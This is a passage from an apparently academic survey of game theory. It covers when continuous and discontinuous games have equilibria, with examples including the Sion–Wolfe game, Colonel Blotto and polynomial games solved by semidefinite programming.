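In the full game, either player can choose a point between h and 1/2. A minimiser who does so beats 0 and h and loses only to 1, which cuts the payoff from 2/5 to 1/5. A maximiser who does so beats h and 1 and loses only to 1/2, which raises the payoff from 2/5 to 3/5. The exploitability is therefore 1/5 on every even grid, however fine. That is more than four times the 1/21 that the players can achieve with the mixtures given earlier.

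Taking the limit of the strategies does not give an equilibrium either. As n grows, h approaches 1/2, and the weak limit of the minimiser's strategies chooses 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5. Against this limit strategy, x = 0 earns 3/5. The limiting pair has an expected payoff of 9/25, not 2/5, and an exploitability of 6/25.

Discretising a game with jumps can still give useful information if only one player is restricted at a time and the payoffs stay as they are. Restricting the maximiser to a grid cannot increase what the maximiser can guarantee, so the value of the restricted game is never above the lower value of the original. Restricting only the minimiser gives a game whose value is never below the original's upper value. Aspect and Ewerhart find that on even grids these two values are 1/3 and 3/7. This approach requires one player's best responses to range over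 the whole interval. Any method that solves finite games on stored points, including the double oracle method described later, must likewise test its strategies against opponents who can choose points outside the stored set.

### Conditions on the jumps

Many games with jumps do have equilibria. In the contest from the previous section, where the higher number in [0, 1] wins, both players choose 1. Price competition is another example. Suppose two sellers have no costs, each can serve at most 2/3 of the customers, and every customer will pay up to 1. Customers go to the cheaper seller first, and at equal prices the sellers split them evenly. If prices are equal and one seller cuts its price slightly, its share of the customers jumps from 1/2 to 2/3.

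This game has no pure equilibrium. At equal positive prices each seller wants to undercut, at unequal prices the cheaper seller wants to charge more, and if both charge 0, either can earn 1/3 by charging 1 to the customers the other cannot serve. But there is a mixed equilibrium in which each seller's price is at most p with probability F(p) = 2 - 1/p, for p between 1/2 and 1. A seller who charges p in that range sells to 2/3 of the customers if the other price is higher and to 1/3 if it is lower, and so earns

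p · [2/3 · (1 - F(p)) + 1/3 · F(p)] = p · (2 - F(p))/3 = 1/3.

A price below 1/2 earns less than 1/3 even if the seller always sells to 2/3 of the customers. No deviation helps, and ties have probability zero.

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published a general theorem in 1986 that covers games like this one. Maskin, in *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms*, gives a special case for two players. It requires that

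- each strategy set is compact and convex, and payoffs are bounded,
- payoffs jump only where the two players' choices coincide, for example at equal prices,
- each player can approach any choice through a sequence of other choices whose payoffs do not end up lower, whatever the opponent does (weak lower semicontinuity),
- the sum of the payoffs is upper semicontinuous, so it never drops suddenly at a point.

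The game then has a mixed equilibrium. The general version allows any finite number of players and finitely many lines of jumps like y = x + 1/2. Reny adds that the proof also shows that, under these conditions, any limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids is an equilibrium of the original game. Grids are therefore reliable for this class of games.

By the third condition, a player can replace each choice with a random one from a small region around it and lose almost nothing. This randomized strategy gives no single point positive probability, and the jumps lie along a few lines, so its payoff varies continuously with the opponents' strategies, and small changes by the opponents cannot reduce it much. The condition on the sum rules out limits at which every player's payoff drops at once.

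The Sion–Wolfe game meets all the theorem's conditions except weak lower semicontinuity. Its payoffs add up to 0 and its jumps lie on two lines. But when y = 1, the maximiser ties by choosing x = 1 and loses by choosing any number slightly below 1, and numbers above 1 are not allowed. The higher-number contest violates this condition at the same point and still has an equilibrium there, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

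The condition on the sum can also fail in economic models. Maskin explains that if firms produce before they learn each other's prices, a tie in prices only moves sales from one firm to the other, and total profit does not jump. If they produce afterwards, a tie can move production to the less efficient firm and reduce total profit. Maskin changed the profits at equal prices, applied the theorem to the changed game, and then proved that its equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original. That argument needs strictly convex costs, where each extra unit costs more than the one before.

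Simon (1987) generalised the theorem. As Reny describes it, Simon saw that it is enough for some other player's payoff to jump up whenever one player's payoff jumps down. The upward jump can be smaller, so the sum of the payoffs does not matter as such.

### Better-reply security

Reny's 1999 condition, better-reply security, does not restrict where payoffs jump. Suppose a sequence of strategy profiles approaches a profile that is not an equilibrium, and the payoffs along the sequence converge. The game is better-reply secure if, in every such case, some player has a strategy that earns more than that player's limiting payoff by a fixed margin, even if the other players change their strategies slightly.

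Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer, who pays at most 1, buys from the cheaper seller and tosses a coin if the prices are equal. If both charge 0.8, the limiting payoffs can be 0.4 each, or 0.8 for one seller and 0 for the other, depending on how a sequence of prices approaches this point. At least one seller always gets 0.4 or less, and that seller can earn 0.7 by charging 0.7, even if the other's price moves by 0.05. Which seller gains this way depends on the sequence, and the definition allows for that. Some seller has such a reply at every pair of prices except (0, 0), which is the equilibrium.

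Reny's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium if the game is better-reply secure, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and payoffs are bounded and quasi-concave in each player's own choice. It covers the two-seller game and also the higher-number contest, which the Dasgupta–Maskin theorem does not cover. In that contest, a player who is losing or tied below 1 can choose 1, which does not lose even if the opponent's choice changes slightly.

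Reny also gives an auction in which the sum of payoffs does drop. Two bidders have private values drawn uniformly from [1, 3], the higher bidder wins and pays their bid, and a coin flip decides ties. Suppose each bids 1 - 1/n if their value is at most 2, and 1 otherwise. A bidder with a high value always beats one with a low value. In the limit, as n grows, both always bid 1, a coin flip decides the winner, and each bidder's expected payoff falls from 5/8 to 1/2. Since both payoffs drop together, even Simon's weaker condition fails. But a bidder who always bids 9/8 earns at least 3/4 as long as the other's strategy is close to always bidding 1, so better-reply security is not violated here. Reny proved that better-reply security holds for a large class of such auctions.

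The theorem is harder to apply to mixed strategies because its condition must then hold for them too. A game is payoff secure if, at any strategy profile, each player has a strategy that guarantees almost their current payoff even when the others change their strategies slightly. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) shows that the Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure in pure strategies but not in mixed strategies.

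For example, let the minimiser choose 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The maximiser earns 2/3 by choosing 0. But if the minimiser moves the choice of 1/2 down by a tiny amount, x = 0 earns only 1/3. By the earlier argument for the lower value, no other strategy of the maximiser is safer, since the minimiser can hold any of them to about 1/3 with a small enough shift. Carmona also constructs quasi-concave games that have no pure ε-equilibrium for small ε. Some are payoff secure and others satisfy Simon's condition, so in general neither property is enough on its own.

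A later version of Reny's result has a short proof that relies on finiteness. This version assumes that every mixed profile that is not an equilibrium has a neighbourhood in which finitely many mixed strategies are enough to give some player a profitable deviation from each profile. Suppose the game had no equilibrium. Because the set of mixed profiles is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, so one finite list of strategies would contain a profitable deviation from every profile. But by Nash's theorem, the game restricted to this list has an equilibrium. No strategy on the list is a profitable deviation from that equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

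The Sion–Wolfe game must violate the assumption, since it has no equilibrium. Every strategy in a finite list of mixed strategies gives almost no probability to a thin enough strip just under 1/2, and the opponents can always move into that strip.

### Letting the solution decide the ties

Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, observe that jumps usually come from something the model leaves open, such as who gets the customers at a tie. They treat the rule that settles such cases as part of the solution rather than part of the game.

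Their example, which Bich and Laraki (2017) work out in detail in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, is set on a highway of length 4. A psychologist from California chooses a location x between 0 and 3, a psychologist from Oregon chooses y between 3 and 4, and each serves the stretch of road closer to them. The Californian gets (x + y)/2 if x < y, and the Oregonian gets the rest. If both choose the border at 3, they split the clients and get 2 each.

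The Oregonian's best choice is 3 whatever the Californian does. The Californian then wants to be as close to 3 as possible without reaching it, because choosing 3 itself lowers the Californian's payoff from almost 3 to 2. There is no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, although the Californian choosing x = 3 - 1/n and the Oregonian choosing y = 3 is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/(2n). If the Californian instead receives 3 and the Oregonian 1 when both choose 3, matching the lengths of road on their sides of the border, then both choosing 3 is an equilibrium.

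The general theorem requires compact metric strategy spaces and bounded, measurable payoffs. It does not require payoffs to be quasi-concave or jumps to lie on particular lines. Under these assumptions, one can always change the payoffs only at the jumps so that the game has a mixed equilibrium. Each new payoff must be an average of payoffs that the original game approaches near that point. The theorem covers the Sion–Wolfe game, but Boudreau and Schwartz's change at x = 1, y = 0 is not allowed, because the original payoff is constant around that point.

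The theorem does not solve the original game, and its answer may not be unique. If the minimiser wins every tie in the Sion–Wolfe game, the value is 0. The maximiser mixes equally between 0 and 1, and the minimiser mixes equally between 1/2 and 1. If the maximiser wins every tie, choosing 1 beats every choice the minimiser can make, so the value is 1. Both rules satisfy Simon and Zame's requirement, and neither value lies between 1/3 and 3/7.

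The approach makes most sense where someone can set the rule. In an auction, for instance, the seller could hold a second round for tied bidders, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders with private values have no reason to misstate them in that round, so the tied bidder with the highest value wins. If the rule is already fixed, the theorem only shows that some other rule would have worked.

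Bich and Laraki relate this to approximate equilibria, which they define as limits of ε-equilibria and their payoffs as ε goes to zero. They prove that every approximate equilibrium is also an equilibrium under some rule of the Simon–Zame kind, as in the highway example, but that the converse fails. A zero-sum game has approximate equilibria only if it has a value, so the Sion–Wolfe game, which has no value, has no approximate equilibria. Carmona and Podczeck (2018), in *The conditions in the existence results for discontinuous games*, show that Reny's conditions for existence do not imply Simon and Zame's, or vice versa.

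### Strategies that put probability "just under" a point

The previous section described mixed strategies whose probabilities need only be finitely additive. In the Sion–Wolfe game, such a strategy can put probability 1/3 on "just under 1/2". Every interval that ends at 1/2 but excludes it, however short, then has probability at least 1/3, although each number in it has probability 0. Ordinary mixed strategies cannot do this, and the proof that the lower and upper values differ relied on that fact.

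*Best-Response Equilibrium* (Milchtaich) uses these strategies to give the game an equilibrium. The minimiser chooses "just under 1/2" with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If the maximiser chooses any fixed x below 1/2, they lose to "just under 1/2" and win against 1, for an expected payoff of -1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. Choosing x = 1/2 or x = 1 also gives 1/3, and any x strictly between 1/2 and 1 gives -1/3. The maximiser can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Neither player can improve on these strategies, so they form an equilibrium with payoff 1/3.

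This works because only one player uses "just under 1/2". If both do, the winner depends on the order of averaging, as in the larger number game. This happens when Aspect and Ewerhart take the finitely additive limit of their even-grid solutions, because both limiting strategies put probability 1/5 just under 1/2.

In 1970, E. B. Yanovskaya proposed a different pair of strategies, in which both players put a probability of about 0.17 just under 1/2. Each strategy guarantees √2 - 1, or about 0.414, against every fixed choice of the opponent. Milchtaich does not accept this pair as an equilibrium, because a fixed number just under 1/2 earns the maximiser only about 0.17, far below the best available payoff. The answer for this game is therefore 1/3 or 0.414, depending on the definition of equilibrium.

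Milchtaich's definition requires each pure strategy to have a well-defined expected payoff against the other players' strategies, and each player's own strategy to give probability zero to choices that fall short of the best payoff by any fixed amount. The payoff of the whole profile may still be undefined, which permits some odd equilibria. Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example both charge "just under 1". For any fixed price p below 1, a seller expects the other's price to be higher with probability 1, and so expects to sell and earn p. Charging just under 1 is then a best response for both, and the price is at the monopoly level, while the ordinary equilibrium price is 0. This happens because each seller evaluates their own price as if they were sure to be the cheaper one, although only one of them can be.

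Best-response equilibria also do not always exist. Milchtaich gives a three-player game with bounded payoffs that has none, and leaves open whether a two-player game with bounded payoffs can lack one. A weaker concept, legitimate equilibrium, always exists when payoffs are bounded. It resolves every ambiguity in favour of the player's current strategy and against any deviation. This condition can be very weak. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a single player chooses a number from [0, 1] and earns 1 if it is rational and 0 if not. If probabilities are defined only for finite unions of intervals, a uniform draw is a legitimate equilibrium, although a number drawn uniformly in the ordinary sense is irrational with probability 1 and earns 0.

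## When an equilibrium must mix over infinitely many strategies

In a large class of continuous games, including all games with polynomial payoffs, at least one equilibrium mixes over finitely many pure strategies, and the payoff functions limit how many each player needs. In other games, including some with very smooth payoffs, every equilibrium has infinite support.

### Finite support in separable games

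A separable game is a continuous game whose payoffs are finite sums of products in which each factor depends on one player's strategy. With two players, each payoff has the form

u(x, y) = Σ aⱼₖ fⱼ(x) gₖ(y),

where f₁, …, fₘ and g₁, …, gₙ are continuous functions and the aⱼₖ are numbers. In a polynomial game the functions are powers such as 1, x and x². Every finite game is separable too, because fⱼ(x) can be 1 when x is option number j and 0 otherwise.

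Each product can be averaged one factor at a time, as in the proof of Glicksberg's theorem, so the first player's mixed strategy affects payoffs only through the averages of f₁, …, fₘ. Two mixed strategies with the same m averages therefore give every player the same payoff, whatever the other players do.

Stein and colleagues prove that every separable game has an equilibrium in which a player with m functions uses at most m + 1 pure strategies. They use Carathéodory's theorem, the geometric result that any weighted average of points in m-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of those points. In the plane, for example, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle whose corners are corners of the polygon.

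The proof has four steps.

1. Turn each pure strategy x into the vector (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)). Because the strategy set is compact and the functions are continuous, these vectors form a compact set K in m-dimensional space.
2. The averages produced by a finite mixture are a weighted average of points in K. Every other mixed strategy is a weak limit of finite mixtures, so its averages are a limit of such points. In finitely many dimensions, the set of all weighted averages of a compact set contains its own limits, so these averages are also a weighted average of points in K.
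3. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most m + 1 points of K are enough to produce the same averages. The corresponding pure strategies, with the same weights, form a finite mixture that is interchangeable with the original strategy.
4. Take any equilibrium, which exists by Glicksberg's theorem, and replace each player's strategy by its finite counterpart. No payoff changes, for the current strategies or for any deviation, so the new profile is also an equilibrium.

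The polynomial game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y uses the functions 1, x and x² for the maximiser and 1, y and y² for the minimiser. With m = 3, each player needs at most four pure strategies. The average of the constant 1 is always 1, so we can leave it out and work with the points (x, x²) in the plane, which lowers the bound to three. The equilibrium found earlier uses one strategy for the maximiser and two for the minimiser.

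Stein and colleagues also give a sharper bound, which depends on the player's rank. A player's rank is the number of functions of their strategy that appear in the other players' payoffs, leaving out constants and any function that is a linear combination of the rest. By the indifference rule, a player in equilibrium can change the weights on the pure strategies in their support without losing anything, and the profile stays an equilibrium if the other players' payoffs from each of their strategies do not change either. A player of rank r therefore needs at most r + 1 pure strategies.

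Their example has two players who choose x and y from [-1, 1] and earn

u₁ = 2xy + 3y³ - 2x³ - x - 3x²y²,
u₂ = 2x²y² - 4y³ - x² + 4y + x²y.

Counting powers up to the third gives a bound of five strategies for each player. But the first player's choice, x, enters the second player's payoff only as x², so the first player has rank 1 and needs at most two strategies. The second player has rank 3 and needs at most four. In the equilibrium that Stein and colleagues computed, the first player chooses -1 with probability 0.5532 and 0.1149 with probability 0.4468, and the second player always chooses 0.7166.

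In the earlier polynomial game, the term -2x² cannot influence the minimiser's choice, and the term -y cannot influence the maximiser's. Removing both leaves x(5y - 2y²), so both ranks are 1 and each player needs at most two strategies, though the minimiser does need two.

These bounds apply to some equilibrium, not to all of them. Suppose two players choose points on a circle, given by angles x and y, and the payoff is cos(x - y), which equals cos x cos y + sin x sin y. If both players choose uniformly from the whole circle, neither can change the expected payoff of 0 by switching, so this is an equilibrium with infinite support. But a player who chooses two opposite points with probability 1/2 each also makes the expected payoff 0 whatever the opponent chooses, and a computer can store that strategy. Stein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of a separable game can be replaced by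 one with finite support and the same payoffs. Infinite support is therefore an obstacle to exact computation only if every equilibrium has it.

A continuous game has finite rank exactly when it is separable, so this argument does not extend to nonseparable continuous games. Some of those games still have finitely supported equilibria. For example, Samuel Karlin proved that the zero-sum game on [0, 1] with payoff 1/(1 + λ(x - y)²) has finitely supported optimal strategies for every λ > 0 (Votroubek 2026, *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games*).

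### Solving polynomial games through their moments

The moments of a mixed strategy are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, where x is the pure strategy played. In a zero-sum polynomial game, one can search over finitely many moments instead of all probability distributions. Parrilo showed how to do this with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that standard solvers handle well.

In the game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y, let b and c be the averages of y and y² under the minimiser's strategy. The maximiser's expected payoff from a pure strategy x is then (5b - 2c)x - 2x² - b. The minimiser wants the smallest number v for which

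- b and c are the first two moments of some distribution on [-1, 1], and
- v + b - (5b - 2c)x + 2x² ≥ 0 for every x in [-1, 1].

Both requirements reduce to conditions on small matrices, though each seems to involve infinitely many conditions. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. A semidefinite program optimises a linear objective subject to linear equations and the condition that certain matrices are positive semidefinite.

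The average of (r + ty)² is r² + 2rtb + t²c. It cannot be negative for any numbers r and t, so the matrix with rows (1, b) and (b, c) must be positive semidefinite. The average of 1 - y² cannot be negative either, so c ≤ 1. On the interval [-1, 1], these two conditions are also sufficient for b and c to be the averages of y and y² under some probability distribution.

For the inequality in x, we use the fact that a quadratic polynomial is non-negative on [-1, 1] exactly when it is a sum of squares plus a non-negative multiple of 1 - x². Again, a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some positive semidefinite matrix reproduces its coefficients.

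The solution is b = 0.56, c = 1 and v = -0.48. Since y² averages 1, all the probability lies on 1 and -1, and the average of 0.56 puts 0.78 of it on 1. The polynomial in the second requirement becomes

2x² - 0.8x + 0.08 = 2(x - 0.2)²,

which is a single square. It is zero only at x = 0.2, so by the indifference rule the maximiser can use no other strategy. The maximiser's problem is the dual of this one, and solvers usually return both solutions together. The maximiser's payoff exceeds the value by 0.4(1 - y²), which is zero only at y = 1 and y = -1. The two polynomials therefore prove that the solution is optimal and also show where the supports lie.

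For payoffs of higher degree, the method needs more moments and larger matrices. If the degree in a player's variable is 2d, matrices with d + 1 and d rows are enough. As Votroubek explains, a theorem of Lukács guarantees that any polynomial non-negative on an interval has a representation like the one above, with no terms of higher degree than the polynomial itself. One semidefinite program therefore solves the game, up to numerical error.

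This guarantee does not carry over to strategies with several coordinates. Laraki and Lasserre (2008), in *Semidefinite Programming for Min-Max Problems and Games*, study compact strategy sets defined by polynomial inequalities, such as boxes and balls. On such sets, a non-negative polynomial may have no representation of the required form, or only one of much higher degree than its own. Numbers can also satisfy the matrix conditions on finitely many moments without being the moments of any distribution.

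Laraki and Lasserre solve a sequence of semidefinite programs, each including higher-order moments than the last. The results approximate the value of the game. In their experiments, a few programs were enough to get a good approximation, and sometimes the exact value. *Max-Min Bilinear Completely Positive Programs* (2026) develops a different sequence for a related class of problems, which includes games with payoffs quadratic in each player's choice. It gives conditions that guarantee an exact result after finitely many steps, while Laraki and Lasserre's method only has a test that detects an exact result when it occurs.

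The programs grow quickly with the number of variables. Votroubek applies the approach to zero-sum games on networks, in which each player plays a polynomial game against each neighbour. A three-player game in which each player chooses one number took about 10 milliseconds. In a security game, two attackers divided resources over four targets and two defenders each protected two of them. The payoffs settled at the fourth program in the sequence, after 3 seconds, but Votroubek could not recover the strategies until the sixth, which took 6 minutes and had more than 25,000 constraints. The computed payoffs were generally more accurate than the strategies. Votroubek has not proved that the sequence converges for network games.

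Moments are also sufficient in polynomial games that are not zero-sum, but the optimisation problem then contains products of different players' unknown moments and is no longer convex. Stein and colleagues solved their two-player example this way, but a general-purpose solver often stopped at local optima.

### Colonel Blotto

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a budget B over n battlefields. A pure strategy is a list of non-negative amounts that add up to B. The player who commits more to a battlefield wins it, and a player's payoff is the number of battlefields won minus the number lost, with ties counting as zero. According to Ganzfried, Émile Borel proposed the game in 1921, Borel and Ville solved it for three battlefields, and Gross and Wagner extended the solution to any number. RAND published Gross and Wagner's work as *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (1950).

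With two battlefields, a player who is ahead on one is behind on the other, so every game is a draw and every strategy is optimal. With three or more, every pure strategy can be beaten. An opponent who knows the strategy can give up one battlefield where it places resources and place slightly more than it does on each of the others, losing one battlefield and winning the rest. With a budget of 1, for example, (1/2, 1/2, 0) beats (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

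The solution for three or more battlefields is to randomise so that the amount on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2B/n. To check it, suppose the opponent plays this way. An amount z then wins a battlefield with probability nz/(2B) if z is at most 2B/n, and with probability 1 if it is larger. The expected payoff there is at most

2 · nz/(2B) - 1 = nz/B - 1.

The amounts add up to B, so the total payoff over all battlefields is at most n - n = 0, and no strategy earns more than 0 against this one. Since the game is symmetric, its value is 0, and both players randomising this way is an equilibrium.

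It remains to show that such a strategy exists, because the amounts must add up to B every time and so cannot be independent. For three battlefields, draw t uniformly from [0, 1] and multiply each of these numbers by 2B/3:

- t, 1 - 2t and t + 1/2 if t is below 1/2,
- t, 2 - 2t and t - 1/2 otherwise.

The three numbers add up to 3/2, so the amounts add up to B, and each number by itself is uniform on [0, 1]. With B = 1 and t = 0.3, for example, the allocation is (0.2, 0.267, 0.533). For other values of n, we can group the battlefields into pairs, plus one group of three if n is odd. We draw a new t for each group, assign t and 1 - t to each pair, and multiply every number by 2B/n.

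Every optimal strategy in this game has infinite support, because no optimal strategy gives positive probability to any single allocation. To prove this, suppose an optimal strategy p gives positive probability to an allocation z. Both players using p is an equilibrium, so z must be a best response to p. Let Pⱼ be the probability that a player using p commits exactly zⱼ to battlefield j. Each Pⱼ is positive because p gives z positive probability.

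Spreading a tiny amount from one battlefield k with zₖ > 0 over the others turns ties there into wins and ties on k into losses. As the amount shrinks to zero, the change in expected payoff approaches the sum of all the other Pⱼ, minus Pₖ. If z puts resources on two or more battlefields, let k be the one among them with the smallest Pₖ. Another of them has a Pⱼ at least as large, and a third battlefield has a positive Pⱼ, so the change is positive. If z puts everything on one battlefield k, then Pₖ is the probability of z, and at least two other battlefields have a Pⱼ at least that large, so the change is again positive. In both cases z is not a best response, which is a contradiction.

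Votroubek cites a stronger result by Brian Roberson, that the amount allocated to each battlefield must have the uniform distribution above. The optimal strategy is still not unique, because the uniform amounts can be combined in many ways that add up to B.

Whether players must randomise depends on how the game scores a lead. Votroubek lists versions that Russell Golman and Scott Page analysed, in which a lead of z on a battlefield earns zᵖ for some p > 0 and the other player loses the same amount. These payoffs are continuous. If p = 1, each player's gains and losses cancel, so every strategy is optimal. If p > 1, committing everything to one battlefield is optimal. If p < 1 and there are at least three battlefields, no pure equilibrium exists.

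### A smooth game on a circle

Blotto payoffs jump, but smooth payoffs can also force infinite support. Suppose two players choose angles x and y on a circle, and the maximiser's payoff is

u(x, y) = 1 + 2 Σ 2⁻ⁿ cos n(x - y), with n = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

The sum equals 3/(5 - 4 cos(x - y)). The payoff is 3 when the two points coincide and falls smoothly to 1/3 when they are opposite, so the maximiser wants to choose the same point as the minimiser.

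If either player chooses a point uniformly from the circle, every cosine averages to zero and the expected payoff is 1, whatever the other player does. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose uniformly, and the value of the game is 1.

There is no other equilibrium. Let q be any optimal strategy for the minimiser. Then U(x, q) ≤ 1 for every x, because q holds the maximiser to the value. The average of U(x, q) over all x on the circle is exactly 1, because the uniform strategy earns 1 against everything. A continuous function that never exceeds 1 and averages 1 must equal 1 everywhere. If cₙ and sₙ are the averages of cos ny and sin ny under q, then

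U(x, q) = 1 + 2 Σ 2⁻ⁿ (cₙ cos nx + sₙ sin nx).

This is a Fourier series, and since the function is constant, every coefficient after the first is zero. The factors 2⁻ⁿ are not zero, so cₙ = sₙ = 0 for every n. The uniform distribution has the same averages. Because sums of sines and cosines can approximate every continuous function on the circle, q gives every continuous function the same average as the uniform distribution, so the two are identical. The same argument applies to the maximiser.

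The proof needs every coefficient in the payoff to be nonzero. If the term with n = 5 were missing, for example, the minimiser could also use the density (1 + cos 5y)/2π. If the sum stops after N terms, the game is separable, and each player can choose among N + 1 evenly spaced points with equal probability. This works because cos ny and sin ny average to zero over these points for n = 1, …, N. With N = 1, these are the two opposite points from the cosine game.

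An optimal mixture needs at least N + 1 points. Suppose one used only the points y₁, …, yₖ with k ≤ N. The product of the functions 1 - cos(y - yⱼ) is zero at all of these points, so its average under the mixture is 0, while its average under the uniform distribution is positive. But the product contains only frequencies up to k, so the two averages would have to agree, which is a contradiction. The number of points therefore grows without limit as terms are added, and the full game has no equilibrium with finite support. A mixture over ten evenly spaced points still comes very close to an equilibrium.

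The same argument works for a simpler payoff on [0, 1], which Votroubek takes from a book by Melvin Dresher. The payoff is d(1 - d), where d = |x - y|. It is the same at distances d and 1 - d, so we can join the ends of the interval to form a circle. The Fourier series is

d(1 - d) = 1/6 - Σ cos(2πnd)/(π²n²),

and again no coefficient is zero. Uniform play on [0, 1] is therefore the only equilibrium, and the value is 1/6.

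### Gross's game and the Cantor distribution

In the game mentioned earlier whose payoff is a ratio of polynomials, each player's only optimal strategy is the Cantor distribution, which is much less regular than a uniform distribution. Oliver Gross constructed that game, the subject of RAND's *A Rational Game on the Square*.

A number drawn from the Cantor distribution is written in base 3, with a fair coin toss setting each digit after the point to 0 or 2. The result always lies in the Cantor set, which remains after removing the open middle third of [0, 1], then the open middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After k steps the remaining pieces have total length (2/3)ᵏ, so the Cantor set has length zero. The distribution, which Geng discusses in *The Cantor Set and The Cantor Function*, therefore has no density. Single numbers have probability zero because each requires one particular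 infinite sequence of tosses.

Votroubek lists a related game from Karlin's 1959 book, which forces only the maximiser to use the Cantor distribution and is easier to check. Both players choose from [0, 1], and with s = y - 1/2, z = x - 1/2 and w = x/3 - 1/2 the payoff is

u(x, y) = s · [(1 + s²z)/(1 + s⁴z²) - 1/(1 + s⁴w²)].

(The thesis omits the square on w.) If the minimiser chooses y = 1/2, then s = 0 and the payoff is 0, so the value is at most 0.

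Suppose the maximiser uses the Cantor distribution. It is symmetric about 1/2, so the part of the first fraction with s²z in the numerator averages to zero, leaving the difference between the averages of 1/(1 + s⁴z²) and 1/(1 + s⁴w²). If the first base-3 digit of x is 0, then x is one third of another Cantor-distributed number, so z has the same distribution as w. If the digit is 2, then z has the same distribution as -w, by symmetry. In both cases z² has the same distribution as w², so the two averages are equal and the expected payoff is 0 for every y. The value of the game is therefore 0.

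To see that the maximiser has no other optimal strategy, replace y by 1 - y. This changes the sign of s and nothing else, so the payoff changes sign. A strategy that guarantees at least 0 against both y and 1 - y must therefore earn exactly 0 against every y. Expanding the fractions in powers of s² then gives one condition for each power k:

- the average of zᵏ is 0 if k is odd,
- the average of zᵏ equals the average of wᵏ if k is even.

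Since w = (z - 1)/3, the second condition expresses each even moment of z in terms of lower ones. For k = 2 it gives 8 · (average of z²) = 1, so the average of z² is 1/8. All the moments follow in this way. On a bounded interval the moments determine the distribution, so the Cantor distribution is the only possibility.

The minimiser has many optimal strategies in this game. Any distribution symmetric about 1/2 earns 0 against every x, whether its support has one point or infinitely many. But the maximiser's only optimal strategy has infinite support, so every equilibrium must include it.

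### Which mixtures can be the only equilibrium

Games with such solutions are easy to find once the payoff can be any continuous function. Glicksberg and Gross proved in *Continuous Games with Given Unique Solutions* (1951) that any pair of distributions on [0, 1] is the only solution of some zero-sum game with a continuous payoff. Their earlier paper, *A Class of Games with Unique Density Function Solutions* (1950), gives a game whose payoff is a ratio of polynomials and whose only solution is a pair of densities. In *Optimal Sets for Games Over the Square* (1952), they showed that a player's full set of optimal strategies can be any non-empty convex set of distributions that contains its weak limits. It can therefore contain both finite and infinite mixtures, or only infinite ones.

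A game with polynomial payoffs always has an equilibrium in which each player mixes over finitely many pure strategies, but polynomial payoffs do not otherwise restrict these mixtures. In *A Note on Polynomial and Separable Games*, Gale and Gross (1958) show by construction that any finite mixed strategies on an interval, one for each player, are the only optimal strategies of some polynomial zero-sum game.

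Their construction uses a polynomial F(x) that is never negative. It is zero only at the points the maximiser is supposed to use and at a few extra points. Against any strategy that could be optimal for the minimiser, the payoff has the form

F(x) · [D(x) - F(x)],

where D depends on how the minimiser's strategy differs from the intended one. If the minimiser plays as intended, D is zero everywhere and the payoff is -F(x)², so the maximiser cannot earn more than 0. If the minimiser uses other points or other weights, D is positive near at least one of the extra points. Close enough to that point, F(x) is still positive but smaller than D(x), so the maximiser earns more than 0. The payoff has matching terms that hold the maximiser to the intended strategy in the same way.

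*Note on unique Nash equilibrium in continuous games* (Rehbeck, 2018) proves the corresponding result for Nash equilibria. If each player's strategy set is a metric space with infinitely many points, any choice of finitely supported mixed strategies is the unique equilibrium of some separable game. If the strategy sets are also subsets of Euclidean space with infinitely many cluster points, the game can be chosen to be polynomial. A cluster point has other points of the set arbitrarily close to it, so every interval of positive length has infinitely many.

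Together with the rank bound, this means the size of the support depends on the degree of the polynomial. If the only equilibrium has a player mixing over k points of an interval, that player's rank is at least k - 1, so some other player's payoff must have degree at least k - 1 in that player's choice. A game that forces a player to mix over 100 points therefore needs a polynomial of degree at least 99. Gale and Gross's construction uses higher degrees than this minimum. Votroubek obtains a polynomial of degree 12 for a game whose only solution is a single point for each player, and notes that such games may be hard to solve numerically because the payoff is so flat near the equilibrium.

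## What a finite mixture can approximate

For every ε > 0, every continuous game has an ε-equilibrium with finite support, even the smooth circle game, which has no exact equilibrium with finite support.

### The proof from a single grid

A continuous payoff on compact strategy sets is uniformly continuous. So for every ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a player who changes their own choice by at most δ changes their payoff by at most ε, whatever the others choose.

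Choose finitely many points in each player's strategy set so that every point of the set lies within δ of a chosen one. If the players may use only these points, the game is finite and has an equilibrium (p, q) by Nash's theorem. Let x be any pure strategy of the first player in the full game, and let x′ be a chosen point within δ of it. Then

U(x, q) ≤ U(x′, q) + ε ≤ U(p, q) + ε.

The first inequality follows from the choice of δ, and the second holds because (p, q) is an equilibrium of the finite game. The same argument applies to every other player, so (p, q) is an ε-equilibrium of the full game. This proof takes no limit, unlike the proof of Glicksberg's theorem. Adam and colleagues also prove the zero-sum case in the course of proving that the double oracle method converges.

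The chosen points must lie in the strategy set. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that an evenly spaced grid may completely miss an oddly shaped set. It also notes that any method that finds best responses by grid search discretises the game too.

If the payoff function has jumps, x and x′ can be arbitrarily close and still give very different payoffs, which is why fine grids fail in the Sion–Wolfe game. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) gives a Blotto game in which, however fine the grid, one player can gain at least 1/12 by deviating from an equilibrium on the grid.

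### Counting grid points

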